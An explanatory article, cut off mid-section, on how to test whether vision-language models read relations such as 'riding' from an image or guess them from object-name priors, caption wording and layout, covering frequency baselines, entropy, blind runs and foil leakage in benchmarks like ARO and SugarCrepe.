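# Testing whether a vision-language model reads the relation in an image or guesses it from the objects

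## How a model can name the right relation without seeing it

A vision-language model takes both images and text as input. Some of these models judge whether a caption fits a photograph, while others write captions or answer questions about a photograph. All of them need more than a list of the objects, because a photograph of a man and a horse may show the man riding the horse, leading it, feeding it or standing next to it. Researchers write each of these possibilities as a triplet of subject, relation and object, such as (man, riding, horse). The relation, which much of the literature calls the predicate, is how the subject and object are connected.

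A model shown a photograph of a man on horseback may return the caption "a man is riding a horse". The caption is true, but the model could have produced it in at least four ways, only one of which depends on the riding shown in the image.

### Four routes to "riding"

When a model only has to choose between captions, the wording can be enough. A language model that never receives the photograph will tend to pick "a man is riding a horse" over "a horse is riding a man", because people seldom write the second. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models* that such models could often identify the true caption on benchmarks with false captions made by shuffling words.

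A model can also guess the right relation from the names of the two objects alone. A prior is a probability set before seeing any evidence from the image, and the object-pair prior is how often each relation occurs in a dataset for a given subject and object. If most training captions with a man and a horse also mention riding, a model that recognises the man and the horse can answer "riding" and will usually be right. One of the two may be enough to prompt a guess. In *Evaluating and Analyzing Relationship Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models*, Wu, Ji and colleagues (2024) linked false relations in models of that time to relations that often occur with the subject alone, with the object alone, or with another relation in the scene.

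A model can also guess the relation from the scene and its layout. A show-jumping arena suggests riding, and so does a man-shaped region above a horse-shaped one. In *SpatialSense*, Yang, Russakovsky and Deng (2019) treated object names and flat image positions as separate cues and asked annotators to find spatial relations that a guess from either cue would get wrong, such as a ball that is in front of a child but appears off to one side. Neau (2026) reports in *RelateAnything* that even on this dataset, a baseline given only the coordinates of the two objects' boxes scored 68.8, compared with 69.0 for Neau's full relation model and 50 for chance.

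Finally, a model can name the right relation by seeing it in the image, for example from the man's legs on either side of the horse and his weight on its back. This is not sharply distinct from using layout, since the positions of the boxes almost fully define "above" but only hint at "riding".

Any of the first three cues can serve as a shortcut, a cue that lets a model answer correctly on a dataset without the ability being tested. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) instead defines a shortcut as a model's decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails when conditions change.

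### How the models score a caption

Vision-language models come in three main kinds, and they turn an image and a caption into a number in different ways.

The first kind of model has two encoders. One converts the image into a vector, the other converts the caption into a vector, and the score is the similarity of the two vectors. The model processes the image and caption separately until it compares these vectors. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the standard example.

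Models such as ViLT, UNITER and LXMERT process the image and the caption jointly. A small output layer, called the matching head, then gives the probability that the caption describes the image. *Do Vision-and-Language Transformers Learn Grounded Predicate-Noun Dependencies?* (Nikolaus, Salin and colleagues, 2022) compares these probabilities directly and counts a success when the true caption scores higher than the false one.

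The third kind generates text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. LLaVA, the Qwen-VL models and today's general assistants work this way. For a caption t made of tokens t₁, t₂, …, tₘ and an image I, the score is the probability of writing exactly that caption:

P(t | I) = P(t₁ | I) × P(t₂ | t₁, I) × … × P(tₘ | t₁ … tₘ₋₁, I)

A tester can also ask the model a question and compare the probabilities it assigns to two possible answers. Some commercial systems return only the finished answer, so the tester has to count right and wrong answers.

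A result found with one kind of score can't be assumed to hold for another. BLIP, a model from 2022, has both a matching head and a text generator, and Lin and colleagues found that the generator ranked captions better. But a generator's score also depends on how likely the sentence is as English, regardless of the image, so it can favor the right caption because of its wording.

### Where the triplets come from

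Measuring an object-pair prior requires images labelled with triplets. The best-known source is *Visual Genome* (Krishna, Zhu and colleagues, 2016), a set of about 108,000 photographs annotated by crowd workers. Workers drew boxes around parts of an image and described each in a phrase, until the image had 50 descriptions. Another worker marked the objects mentioned in each phrase, and workers connected these objects in a further task. The phrase "woman in shorts is standing behind the man" gives the triplets (woman, in, shorts) and (woman, behind, man). The team started with descriptions because workers who were asked directly for relations kept supplying easy and frequent ones, such as a man wearing a shirt.

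COCO, a collection of Flickr photographs with five written captions each, has no triplets, so researchers extract them from the captions. Wu and colleagues ran a parser over all the captions to obtain a list of relations. Visual Genome's photographs come from COCO, and PSG, a later dataset with 56 relation types, uses images found in both. A test set made from any of these collections may contain images the model was trained on, so Wu and colleagues built their questions on a different image set.

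All these datasets are heavily skewed toward a few relations. *Haystack* (Lorenz, Barthel and colleagues, 2023) reports that "on", "beside" and "over" make up 52% of all relation labels in PSG, and that more than a quarter of the relation types have fewer than 100 examples. *Unbiased Scene Graph Generation from Biased Training* (Tang, Niu and colleagues, 2020) gives three reasons for the skew. Some combinations of objects and relations are more common in the world, such as people rather than dogs carrying bags. Annotators save effort by writing "person beside table" instead of describing someone eating at it. And people habitually say "person on bike" where "riding" would be more exact.

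In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026), Kamath, Hessel and colleagues argue that people who write captions follow the ordinary rules of conversation and leave out what is obvious or beside the point. People write "a poster above a bed" but hardly ever "a bed under a poster". Kamath and colleagues estimate that only 0.1% of the captions in LAION, a web-scale training set, actually use a spatial preposition to describe the picture, compared with 3.7% in COCO. They also had people caption the same 100 COCO images under different instructions. With COCO's original instructions, 8 captions contained a true spatial statement and 2 contained a negation. Asking for object positions raised the spatial count to 21, and asking for negations raised the negation count to 52. The gaps therefore come largely from how annotators understand their task, and more captions of the same sort would not fill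 them.

Another defect is that annotators record relations that hold but almost never record that one does not. A missing label doesn't mean a relation is false, as Lorenz and colleagues stress, because most images contain true relations that nobody wrote down. For example, a man labeled only as riding a horse is also sitting on it. Neau measured the effect on Haystack, a test set by Lorenz and colleagues in which annotators did mark relations as false. The same predictions had an average precision (a measure that drops when false claims rank above true ones) of 0.035 when every unmarked case counted as false, and 0.56 when only the cases that a person had inspected and rejected did.

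### What the tests compare

Write s for the subject, o for the object, r for the relation and I for the image. Every test in this field is in some way a comparison of two probabilities:

P(r | s, o) and P(r | s, o, I)

The object-pair prior is the probability of a relation given only the names of the two objects. It can be compared with the probability of the relation given the names and the image. If the two probabilities are equal for every image, the image adds nothing beyond the names. The logarithm of the ratio of the second probability to the first, called pointwise mutual information, measures how much a particular image changes the probability of the relation.

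Suppose that among 100 training images with a man and a horse, the man rides the horse in 60, stands beside it in 25, leads it in 10 and feeds it in 5. Given a new photograph of a man riding a horse, a model assigns "riding" a probability of 0.97, up from the training frequency of 0.60, a gain of about 0.7 bits. Given a photograph of a man leading a horse, the same model assigns "leading" a probability of 0.90, up from 0.10, a gain of about 3.2 bits. The image can add little to the probability of a relation that is already common, so even a high score on a test set full of common relations is weak evidence that the model uses the image.

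A gap between the two probabilities shows that something in the image I mattered, but I contains the scene and the layout as well as the relation, so the gap could come from the arena or the position of the boxes. A stricter comparison includes the box positions in both probabilities, so that they cancel out. Each probability can also mean two things: it can describe counts in the dataset or the output of a particular model.

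### A shortcut on offer and a shortcut in use

These two readings correspond to two questions that discussions of benchmarks often confuse: whether a dataset offers a shortcut, and whether a given model uses it. The first question is about the dataset, so one can answer it without any vision-language model, whereas the second is about the particular model.

Geirhos and colleagues use a toy example to separate the shortcuts a dataset allows from the one a model learns. They trained a simple network to tell stars from moons in images where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network could solve the task by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or by location, and all three rules fit the data equally well. It learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes changed places. A convolutional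 network, which applies the same filters at every position, could not have learned that shortcut from the same images.

Current models differ in the same way. *Prior Bias in Vision Language Models on UML Diagram Interpretation*, a 2026 study, used software diagrams in which arrows relate named components, and reversed an arrow so that the drawing contradicted what the names suggest. Accuracy fell by 40.5% for InternVL3.5 and by 26.4% for Qwen3, two open model families. It fell by 10% for GPT-5.4 Mini and hardly at all for GPT-5.4. The names were equally suggestive for all of them, so the result shows that a model doesn't have to rely on a shortcut just because one is available. However, the study tested diagrams rather than photographs, and it does not show that GPT-5.4 avoids the shortcut elsewhere.

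### When a prior becomes an error

It would be wrong to conclude that a good model has no priors. Tang and colleagues point out that the same skewed statistics let a model discard "apple wearing hat" at no cost, and prefer "person reading book" to "person eating book". Bayes' rule says how much weight such knowledge deserves. For a man and a horse:

odds of riding over leading, given the image = prior odds × (how well the image fits riding ÷ how well it fits leading)

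With the invented counts above, the prior odds favour "riding" over "leading" by six to one. If a hedge hides most of the scene and what remains fits both relations equally, "riding" is the best answer, and it will be right in six of every seven cases where the true relation is one of these two. If the photograph plainly shows a man on foot holding a lead rope, the image may favour "leading" by a thousand to one, and the prior should not change the answer. A model that still answers "riding" has given the image too little weight.

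*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, a 2023 paper on synthetic data, defines shortcut bias as a model's reliance on the shortcut cue minus the reliance of the optimal classifier for the same data. A model that relies on the cue exactly as much as the optimal classifier does has a bias of zero.

A prior also misleads when the test data come from a different population than the prior did. Lin and colleagues give the example of two captions, "people are cooking in a kitchen" and "people are posing in a kitchen". The cooking caption is slightly more likely as text, so a generator's raw score is biased toward it on a test set where both captions are true equally often.

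Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, describes a case with practical consequences. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B had to say whether a construction worker was in danger from an excavator, on 355 pairs of images that differed in how near the worker stood. Zhou writes the model's score for "hazard" as

S = b + Δ·r + ε

where r is 1 for a near worker and 0 for a far one, Δ is the effect of moving the worker closer, ε is noise, and b is the score that remains when the worker is far away. If b is well above zero, the model raises false alarms however reliably it registers distance. That is what happened. The two models scored the near image above the far one in 79% and 73% of pairs, and Zhou could read the distance relation from their internal activations, yet they called 74% and 100% of the far scenes hazardous. An accuracy figure alone would have fitted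 two other explanations equally well: that the models missed the worker or the machine, or that they failed to register the distance.

### The tests in working order

Most of the tests are ablations, which remove or neutralise one part of the input to show how the output changes. The easiest ones to run are a sensible place to start.

1. Count the relations for each pair of object names in the training data, and score the resulting lookup table on the test items. This frequency baseline, which Zellers, Yatskar and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Neural Motifs*, never receives an image, and it shows how large the shortcut on offer is.
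2. Run the model blind, with no image or with an empty or unrelated one.
3. Mask, swap or replace words in the caption. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, from 2022, has 23,937 items that pit captions like "the horse is eating the grass" against the same words with subject and object exchanged.
4. Remove the subject or the object from the image, or from the model's internal version of it. *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, from 2026, overwrites the image tokens of one object with an average, and as a control overwrites equally many tokens chosen at random.
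5. Subtract the prior from the prediction and see which answers change.
6. Test on items where guessing cannot pay, such as the mirrored pairs of Nikolaus and colleagues, in which the true caption for one image is the false caption for the other.

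## How much the object names alone give away

Whatever the frequency baseline gets right on a test set, a model could also get right from the object names alone.

### Building the table

1. Divide the labelled images into a training set and a test set. Divide by image and not by triplet, because one photograph of a bookcase may supply thirty copies of (book, on, shelf), and some of them would otherwise land on each side.
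2. Fix the list of names. Merge plurals and spelling variants, and decide whether "wears" and "wearing" are one relation or two. VG150, the version of Visual Genome that most of this research uses, has 150 object types and 50 relations, and it keeps "wears" and "wearing" apart.
3. Go through the training triplets and count how often each relation occurs with each ordered pair of subject and object.
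4. For each test item, look up the pair and return the relation with the highest count.
5. If the pair never occurs in training, back off to single names. Find the commonest relation for the subject with any object, and the commonest for the object with any subject, and return whichever makes up the larger share of its name's counts. If both names are new, return the commonest relation overall.
6. Compare the answers with the test labels, and note how many of them came from backing off.

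The order of the names matters because annotators usually describe a pair from one side only. In *The Topology and Language of Relationships in the Visual Genome Dataset*, Abou Chacra and Zelek found that when annotators labeled one object "above" another, they also labeled the second "under" the first in only about 2% of cases. People were the subject in about 84% of the triplets that involved people, and the object in 19%. The table may therefore have hundreds of counts for (man, horse) and a handful for (horse, man).

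When a test offers a true and a false caption, the table's answer is the caption whose relation has the higher count for that pair of objects, and a tie scores half a point. Many developers do not publish the training data of their vision-language models, so a tester often has to count triplets in a substitute, such as Visual Genome or parsed COCO captions. A low score for the table is then only weak evidence that the model has no useful prior, since the model may have learned one from its own training data.

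### A worked example

Suppose the training set has 200 triplets covering three pairs. The counts are invented.

| Subject and object | Counts | Table's answer | Share right | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man, horse | riding 60, beside 25, leading 10, feeding 5 | riding | 60% | 1.49 |
| cup, saucer | on 45, beside 5 | on | 90% | 0.47 |
| dog, frisbee | catching 20, carrying 15, chasing 15 | catching | 40% | 1.57 |

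If the test set has the same proportions, the table gets 60 + 45 + 20 = 125 of 200 items right, or 62.5%.

Accuracy depends only on the commonest relation for each pair. Conditional entropy also takes in how the remaining cases divide. *A visual introduction to information theory* (2022) describes it as the uncertainty about one thing that remains after observing another. Here it is the uncertainty about the relation that remains once the names are known:

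H(relation | subject, object) = Σ p(s, o) × [ −Σ p(r | s, o) log₂ p(r | s, o) ]

The inner sum runs over the relations and gives the last column of the table. The outer sum averages that column, weighting each pair by how often it occurs: 0.5 × 1.49 + 0.25 × 0.47 + 0.25 × 1.57 = 1.26 bits. The value for the dog and the frisbee is close to the maximum for three relations, which is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits.

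Without the object names, the eight relations in the example have an entropy of 2.66 bits. Knowing the names therefore removes 1.40 bits, slightly more than half of the uncertainty, and the rest would have to come from the image.

Rare pairs can distort both accuracy and conditional entropy. Suppose we add 50 pairs that occur once each, such as a monk pushing a bicycle. A table tested on its own training data gets all 50 right, because the only relation it has recorded for each pair is the one in the test item. Accuracy rises to 175 of 250, or 70%, and conditional entropy falls to 1.00 bit, because a pair with a single count has an entropy of zero. But suppose that only 20 of these 50 pairs show the same relation again in new photographs, and that the true entropy for each pair is 2 bits. The correct figures are then 58% and 1.40 bits, so adding the rare pairs has made the table less accurate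 even though both measured figures improved.

Scoring the table on held-out images avoids the accuracy error. If there are too few images to split, a tester can subtract each item's own triplet from the counts before looking up its object pair, so that a pair with one count becomes an unseen pair. To estimate the entropy, the tester can add a small constant to every count, so that no relation has zero probability, and then average −log₂ of the probability the table gives to the correct relation in each held-out item. Apart from sampling error, this average is never lower than the true conditional entropy.

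*Image-Level Attentional Context Modeling Using Nested-Graph Neural Networks* (2018) gives the entropy of Visual Genome's 50 relations as 2.44, against a maximum of 3.91. These figures must be in nats, since 3.91 is the natural logarithm of 50. In bits they are 3.5 and 5.6. The paper also gives a conditional entropy of 2.37, but that figure conditions on one randomly chosen item from the same image, not on the subject and object of the relation. The small drop from 2.44 therefore doesn't show that object names reveal little about the relation.

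### The table against trained models

Zellers and colleagues introduced the baseline after counting the relations in Visual Genome. The most common relation for a pair of objects was right 70% of the time, and the five most common included the right one 97% of the time. But knowing the relation helped little in guessing the objects.

These percentages come from a dataset in which about 91% of the labelled relations were either geometric, such as "above", or possessive, such as "has" and "wearing". Only 8.7% were activities, such as carrying or eating. The 70% therefore mainly reflects relations like shirts on men and windows in buildings, and the figure for activities like riding and feeding could be quite different.

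The researchers then compared the table with trained models on recall at 50, the share of an image's annotated triplets that appear among a system's 50 most confident proposals. Given the true boxes and object names, the table scored 59.9. An earlier neural network, which the team had rebuilt with a better object detector, scored 59.3, and the team's new network, MotifNet, scored 65.2. All three scored below 70 because a system also has to find which of the many object pairs in an image the annotators had connected.

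Even MotifNet's lead is not clear evidence that it reads relations from the image. The network adds a learned bias for each pair of object names to its visual evidence, so it contains something close to a frequency table. *An Interpretable Model for Scene Graph Generation* (Zhang, Shih and colleagues, 2018) starts with an explicit frequency table and trains visual and spatial modules to correct it. The resulting system won that year's Open Images competition for detecting relations. On the validation images, adding these modules to the table and object detector raised recall at 50 only from 73.0 to 74.4, but raised mean average precision on relations from 26.5 to 35.0.

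### Micro and macro accuracy

Neau repeated the comparison in September 2026 with a newer model, RelateAnything, and simpler scoring. For each pair of objects that annotators had connected, the table and the model each gave one relation. The table used the true object names and the benchmark's own label statistics. The model received the image and the boxes but no names, and Neau had trained it on other data.

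Micro accuracy is the share of all test items that a system gets right. Macro accuracy is the average of its accuracies on each relation, so "feeding" counts as much as "on". In the worked example, the table's micro accuracy is 62.5%. Its macro accuracy is only 37.5%, because it gets every case of "riding", "on" and "catching" right and every case of the other five relations wrong.

The same split appears on all three of Neau's datasets. IndoorVG is a set of indoor scenes.

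| Dataset | Test pairs | Micro: table | Micro: model | Macro: table | Macro: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VG150 | 152,535 | 68.4 | 57.7 | 18.9 | 35.1 |
| PSG | 13,623 | 50.9 | 43.3 | 20.7 | 31.6 |
| IndoorVG | 29,175 | 67.9 | 57.3 | 29.8 | 38.4 |

The 68.4 on VG150 is close to the 70% that Zellers and colleagues found, so the older figure was not an artefact of rare pairs. Neau concludes from the micro columns only that a measure does not test understanding of relations if a table without pixels can come first on it. The results do not show that images are useless. They also do not show that the model is weak, since it was not given the object names that made the table score well.

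Guessing from the object names can also raise macro accuracy. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Unbiased Scene Graph Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) studied mean recall, which likewise averages over relations, and found that many rare relations occur with very few pairs of object types. In Visual Genome, "on" joins more than 4,000 different pairs, but "flying in" joins only two, planes with planes and kites with snow. The team changed a trained MotifNet's answers to "flying in" for every instance of these two kinds of pair, without checking the images. Its mean recall at 100 rose from 17.2 to 18.4. Doing the same for the six relations with the fewest pairs raised it to 22.9.

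The choice of table matters here as well. A table that returns the commonest relation suits micro accuracy. To suit macro accuracy, it should divide each count by the total for that relation before picking the highest:

count(s, r, o) ÷ count(r)

A relation that occurs almost only with one pair then becomes the answer for that pair, even if "on" is more common there. So part of the table's macro deficit in Neau's results comes from the rule for picking an answer, not from a lack of information in the names. A model's high macro score should be compared with this second table's score. Li and colleagues also suggest giving more weight in the average to relations that occur with many different pairs.

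### Comparing the two item by item

Two systems with similar averages may be right on the same items or on different ones. To find out which, a tester sorts the items into four groups: both right, only the table right, only the model right, and neither right.

On PSG, Neau's model was right and the table wrong on 12.8% of the pairs, and at least one of them was right on 63.7%. By subtraction, both were right on 30.5%, only the table on 20.4%, and neither on 36.3%. Across the three datasets, pairs that only the table got right were about 2.4 times as common as pairs that only the model got right.

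The model's accuracy on the pairs that the table gets wrong is the most useful number here. The table failed on 49.1% of the PSG pairs, and the model got about a quarter of those right (12.8 ÷ 49.1). On VG150, the model got about 22% of the table's failures right. It can't have found these answers by looking up the most common relation for the object names, but it may have used the layout of the boxes or made a lucky second choice.

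The items that only the table gets right need the same caution. Some are errors by the model. In others, the model only words the relation differently, and the table matches because it was counted from the dataset's own labels and so reproduces the annotators' wording. If the annotators wrote "wears" and the model answers "wearing", exact matching marks the answer wrong, although both words describe the same relation.

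The lookup table can also be built from a model's own answers, to show whether the model guesses from the object names. Neau took a model's predictions on half of the VG150 test images, recorded its most common answer for each pair of names, and checked how many of its predictions on the other half matched the table. For two versions of OvSGTR, a rival to RelateAnything that receives object names as input, 88% and 90% of the predictions matched. The conditional entropy of their answers given the names was about 0.4 nats, or 0.6 bits. For RelateAnything, 69% to 70% matched, and the conditional entropy was about 1.2 nats.

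The ordinary frequency table matches 68.4% of the annotators' labels on VG150, so an accurate model would agree with the table roughly 70% of the time, and a model that agrees 90% of the time does so too often. The comparison is loose because Neau ran the lookup on each model's 50 top-ranked pairs, using detected object names, rather than on the annotated pairs with their true names.

### Triplets that training and test data share

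The object-pair prior is one of three priors that, in Neau's analysis, recall rewards. Another comes from the choice of training data. If a model trains on the same kinds of triplets that the benchmark contains, it can score well by agreeing with the annotators' habits, even when no image appears in both sets. Neau measures this with the shared triplet mass:

shared triplet mass = training relations whose full triplet also occurs in the benchmark ÷ all training relations

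Each occurrence of a triplet in the training data is counted separately. The count uses the full triplet because the relation word alone is misleading. For example, a person on a horse and a book on a table share the word "on" but little else. Of the relations in RelateAnything's training data, 53.4% use a relation word from VG150, but only 12.8% match a full VG150 triplet. OvSGTR was fine-tuned on VG150's own training set, where 90.9% match a full triplet.

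Models with high overlap had good overall recall but did poorly on rare relations. Given true boxes and names, OvSGTR had a recall at 50 of 39.9 on VG150, but it recovered none of the relations with fewer than 50 test examples. Neau also trained one trial model with a larger share of Visual Genome annotations. It reached a recall of 54.3 on VG150, the best result that Neau knew of for a model not trained on that benchmark, but it was the worst of Neau's models on every measure of rare relations.

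Shared mass can be low simply because two datasets cover different kinds of scene. VG150's training data share 95.7% of their relation words with IndoorVG but only 10.4% of their full triplets, mainly because an indoor dataset doesn't need labels for skies and streets. It helps to report the overlap in relation words and in object pairs separately. Neau designed both this measure and the model that looks good when it is applied, but the calculation is simple and anyone with the two sets of labels can repeat it.

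### Learning which pairs annotators label

The remaining prior, which Neau calls annotation propensity, is about which pairs of objects annotators label rather than which relation they choose. An image with 11 objects has 110 ordered pairs, but PSG's annotators labelled about six relations per image. A system therefore gets higher recall if it ranks first the pairs that annotators tend to label, whether or not it understands how the objects are related.

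Visual Genome's annotators mostly connected objects whose boxes overlap, and Zellers and colleagues calculated that a perfect classifier restricted to overlapping boxes would still reach 91% recall. When a detector supplied the boxes and names, adding this restriction to the frequency table raised its recall at 50 from 23.5 to 26.2. MotifNet, the best model of its day, scored 27.2 in the same setting, only one point higher.

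RelateAnything has a separate component that estimates whether a pair of objects is likely to have a label, so Neau could switch it off. Keeping it improved recall on the ordinary benchmarks. On SpatialSense, where people had judged each statement true or false, removing it raised the AUC (the probability that a true statement ranks above a false one) by 0.03 to 0.05 for every directional relation, such as "to the left of". Only the two relations that involve contact got worse. The AUC for all relations together changed by only 0.005, so an overall score would have hidden the effect.

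Annotators' tendency to label some pairs and not others also distorts the apparent error rate. At one confidence threshold, a version of the model proposed 39,516 relations on PSG's test images. About 11% matched an annotated triplet, another 11% put a different relation on an annotated pair, and 78% were for pairs that annotators had not labeled. It is impossible to tell from the labels how many of that last group are false.

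General vision-language models have the reverse problem. When Neau gave Qwen3-VL-32B the true regions and asked it to describe relations in its own words, the model named about 14 per image and covered only 35.5% of the annotated pairs. Its recall at 50 was 15.6. Most of that shortfall comes from pairs the model did not mention, so the low recall is poor evidence about whether it can recognise a relation when asked directly.

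### What to report beside a relation score

- Give the frequency table's score on the same items and with the same measure. State whether its object names are the true ones or a detector's, and how many answers came from backing off. When Zellers and colleagues kept the true boxes but let a detector name the objects, the table's recall at 50 fell from 59.9 to 32.4.
- Give both micro and macro accuracy, with the number of test items for each relation. Beside the macro score, put the table that divides by each relation's total.
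- Give the model's accuracy on the items that the table gets wrong.
- Give the conditional entropy of the relation on held-out images, and say whether it is in bits or nats.
- Give the shared triplet mass between the training data and the benchmark, if the training data are available.
- Say whether a system may propose several relations for one pair. For Neau's model, this choice changed recall at 50 by 11.6 points on VG150 and 19.0 on PSG.
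- If a detector supplies the boxes, give its confidence threshold and its limit on the number of boxes. On VG150 these two settings moved the highest attainable recall by 19 points. Say also whether several detections of one object can each earn credit, since forbidding this cut a published model's recall at 50 by 12%.
- Include at least one result on statements that a person has checked and marked false, because recall does not penalise a model for asserting relations that are not there.

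## Running the test without the image

The frequency table uses only the two object names. A vision-language model also has the rest of the wording, the answer options and what it learned in training, so it may guess better than the table. A blind run measures how well it guesses. The tester gives the model the text of each item without its image and scores the answers as usual. If the score barely drops, the score with images is weak evidence that the model uses them.

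### Ways to take the image away

Testers remove the image in several ways, which do not all measure the same thing:

- Leave the image out and send the prompt unchanged. This works for models that generate text. A two-encoder model such as CLIP needs some image to compare the caption with.
- Leave the image out, tell the model so, and ask for its best guess.
- Send a blank image. Any model can score a caption against it, but blank images are rare in training data, and the answers may change for that reason alone.
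- Send an image that belongs to another item. An easy way to assign one is to shift the list of items by a fixed number of places. *Readout Blindness* (2026) pairs up the items of a relation test with a shift of 997.
- Give the captions to a language model that takes no images, and let it pick the likelier one.
- Train a text-only model on some of the benchmark's own questions and answers, and test it on the rest.

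Dong, Luo and colleagues (2025) ran three of these variants on one task in *Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans*. A picture shows a boy and a girl at a table with objects on it. The model plays one of the children and picks one of four sentences, such as "I prefer mine" or "You prefer yours". Random guessing would get 25% right.

| Model | No image | Blank image | Unrelated image |
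|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.3% | 63.3% | 26.6% |
| Gemma-3 | 65.7% | 63.3% | 39.1% |
| Ovis2-8B | 48.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 39.1% | 42.2% | 48.4% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 34.4% | 27.3% | 21.1% |
| Ovis2-4B | 2.3% | 7.0% | 31.2% |
| InternVL2.5-4B | 0.0% | 14.1% | 7.0% |

A tester would conclude from the first column that GPT-4o can do most of this task without the picture, and from the last column that it can do none of it. Llama-4-Scout shows the opposite pattern. Among these conditions, it does best with an unrelated picture, but still scores far below the 85.7% it reached with the right one.

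The prompt explains part of this. It names the speaker, the child who is looking at the object, and the object's owner, so a model can work out the answer from the text alone. GPT-4o's 70.3% is therefore not a guess from priors. An unrelated picture contradicts the text, so the last column may mostly measure how a model handles the conflict. The task is about ownership and point of view, not relations like riding, but the same problem can arise in any test whose prompt describes the scene.

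Random guessing would almost never produce a score of zero, since each score seems to rest on 128 items. The models that scored zero must have refused, answered outside the four options or made the same mistake every time. A blind run should count such replies separately, because a refusal doesn't show what the model could have guessed.

Neau tested relation predictions with a blank image and counted how many of RelateAnything's first choices on PSG stayed the same. Only 1–5% of the spatial relations did, compared with 21–28% of the others, which Neau calls semantic. Neau concludes that the model gets positions from the boxes and appearance from the pixels. The low spatial figure fits this explanation poorly, because both runs scored the same pairs of objects, so answers based on the boxes should have stayed the same. The blank image may instead have disrupted the model's predictions. The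 test also measured only whether the answers changed, not whether they were correct.

### How a false caption gives itself away

A model can often pass a two-caption test without the image because of the foil, a false caption made by slightly changing a true one. The best-known case is ARO, the 2022 benchmark from *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*. Its relation foils swap the subject and object. Its images for these tests come from Visual Genome, each cropped to the smallest box that holds both objects.

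At the time, most models scored near or below the 50% chance level. For a photograph of a horse eating grass, BLIP assigned an 81% probability to "the grass is eating the horse". The team concluded that the models had poor relational understanding.

But anyone can reject that caption without the photograph, because grass does not eat. Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Linguistic Priors in Measuring Compositional Generalization of Vision-Language Models*, measured how far this gets a model that takes no images. For a caption of n tokens x₁ … xₙ, they computed the average surprise per token:

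−1/(n − 1) × Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), summed from i = 2 to n

They then picked the caption with the lower value. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, chose correctly on 85.07% of ARO's relation items. Language models up to fifty times its size did no better than about 85%. CLIP scored 59.79%, and BLIP's matching head scored 53.35%.

A model could score 85% from the wording alone, but CLIP and BLIP did not use this shortcut, so the leak did not inflate their scores. Their low scores still show that they neither read the relation nor ruled out the foil as absurd. The leak matters more for high scores, because a model can get one either by reading the relation in the image or by choosing the more plausible caption.

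One example is NegCLIP, which the ARO team made by training CLIP further on COCO, with swapped captions as the wrong answers. In a replication by Wu and colleagues, it scored 80.50% on the relation test, well above CLIP but still below the blind GPT-2. To find the source of the gain, Wu and colleagues isolated the "hard" items, the roughly 15% of the benchmark where the false caption gets the better average score from three language models. A model should do worse on these items than on the rest only if it relies on how plausible the captions are.

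Wu and colleagues reported the results for the relation test in a later version of the paper. They kept only relations with at least ten hard items, which removed 80% of the relation types, so the fair comparison below is between the middle and last columns.

| Model | All items | All items, kept relations | Hard items, kept relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 59.79% | 53.52% | 55.90% |
| CLIP, trained further without swapped captions | 60.01% | 53.11% | 50.48% |
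| NegCLIP | 80.50% | 60.94% | 48.62% |
| BLIP, matching head | 53.35% | 62.26% | 64.80% |

NegCLIP falls from 80.50% to 48.62%, but most of that drop comes from a change in which relations are tested. When the relations are kept the same, it loses 12.3 points, while CLIP gains 2.4. NegCLIP also scores slightly below plain CLIP on the hard items. The extra training seems to have taught it which captions sound wrong, but little about reading the relation in the image.

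A June 2026 paper, *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality*, still lists ARO among five widely used benchmarks. *Readout Blindness*, from October 2026, takes its main items from ARO's relation test but keeps only those with "left" and "right". This is a sensible choice, because "the man is to the left of the tree" is about as plausible as the reverse. But annotators tend to make people the subject, so a rule that ignores the image and picks the caption starting with the person could still beat chance.

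### Filtering foils until text-only scorers fail

Other benchmarks have the same leak as ARO. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested two text-only scorers, one that rates how plausible a sentence is and one that checks its grammar, by always picking the caption with the higher score. On nine of ten existing benchmark tasks, these scorers beat all 17 CLIP models. Fixed rules had generated the foils by exchanging, replacing or shuffling words, which produced captions such as "olives and grapes inside a plate".

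The team's own benchmark, SugarCrepe, starts from COCO captions and makes the foils in three stages:

1. ChatGPT rewrites each true caption, with instructions to keep the result sensible and grammatical. It might change "a man sitting in front of a laptop computer" to "a man standing in front of a laptop computer".
2. People compare each foil with the image and discard any that happen to be true. Replacing "child" with "girl", for instance, may leave a caption correct.
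3. The team removes items until neither scorer can tell the captions apart.

In the last stage, the team subtracts the foil's rating from the true caption's rating for every item, once for plausibility and once for grammar. These two differences place the item on a square grid centred on zero. Each cell has an opposite cell, where the foil leads by as much as the true caption leads in the first. The team keeps the same number of items from both. If one cell holds 60 items and its opposite holds 20, the team keeps all 20 and a random 20 of the 60. Picking the higher-rated caption then succeeds half the time in every pair of cells, and so half the time overall.

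The finished set has 7,512 items, and 1,406 of them replace the relation. The others change objects or attributes, so anyone interested in relations should report that subset separately. SugarCrepe has no foils made by inserting "not", because a scorer could pick out the foil from that word alone. The team retested methods that train on altered captions, as NegCLIP does, and found much smaller gains than on the older benchmarks.

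The balance holds only for the two scorers in the filter. People wrote the true captions and ChatGPT wrote the foils, so a text model that recognises ChatGPT's style might still have an advantage.

### Frontier models without images

The largest recent blind run covers visual questions in general, not relations. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, tested Gemini-3-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks. Three consist of medical or microscopy questions, and three of academic or video questions. The team removed the images and left the prompts unchanged, including instructions to answer from the image. It defines the mirage score as

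mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images

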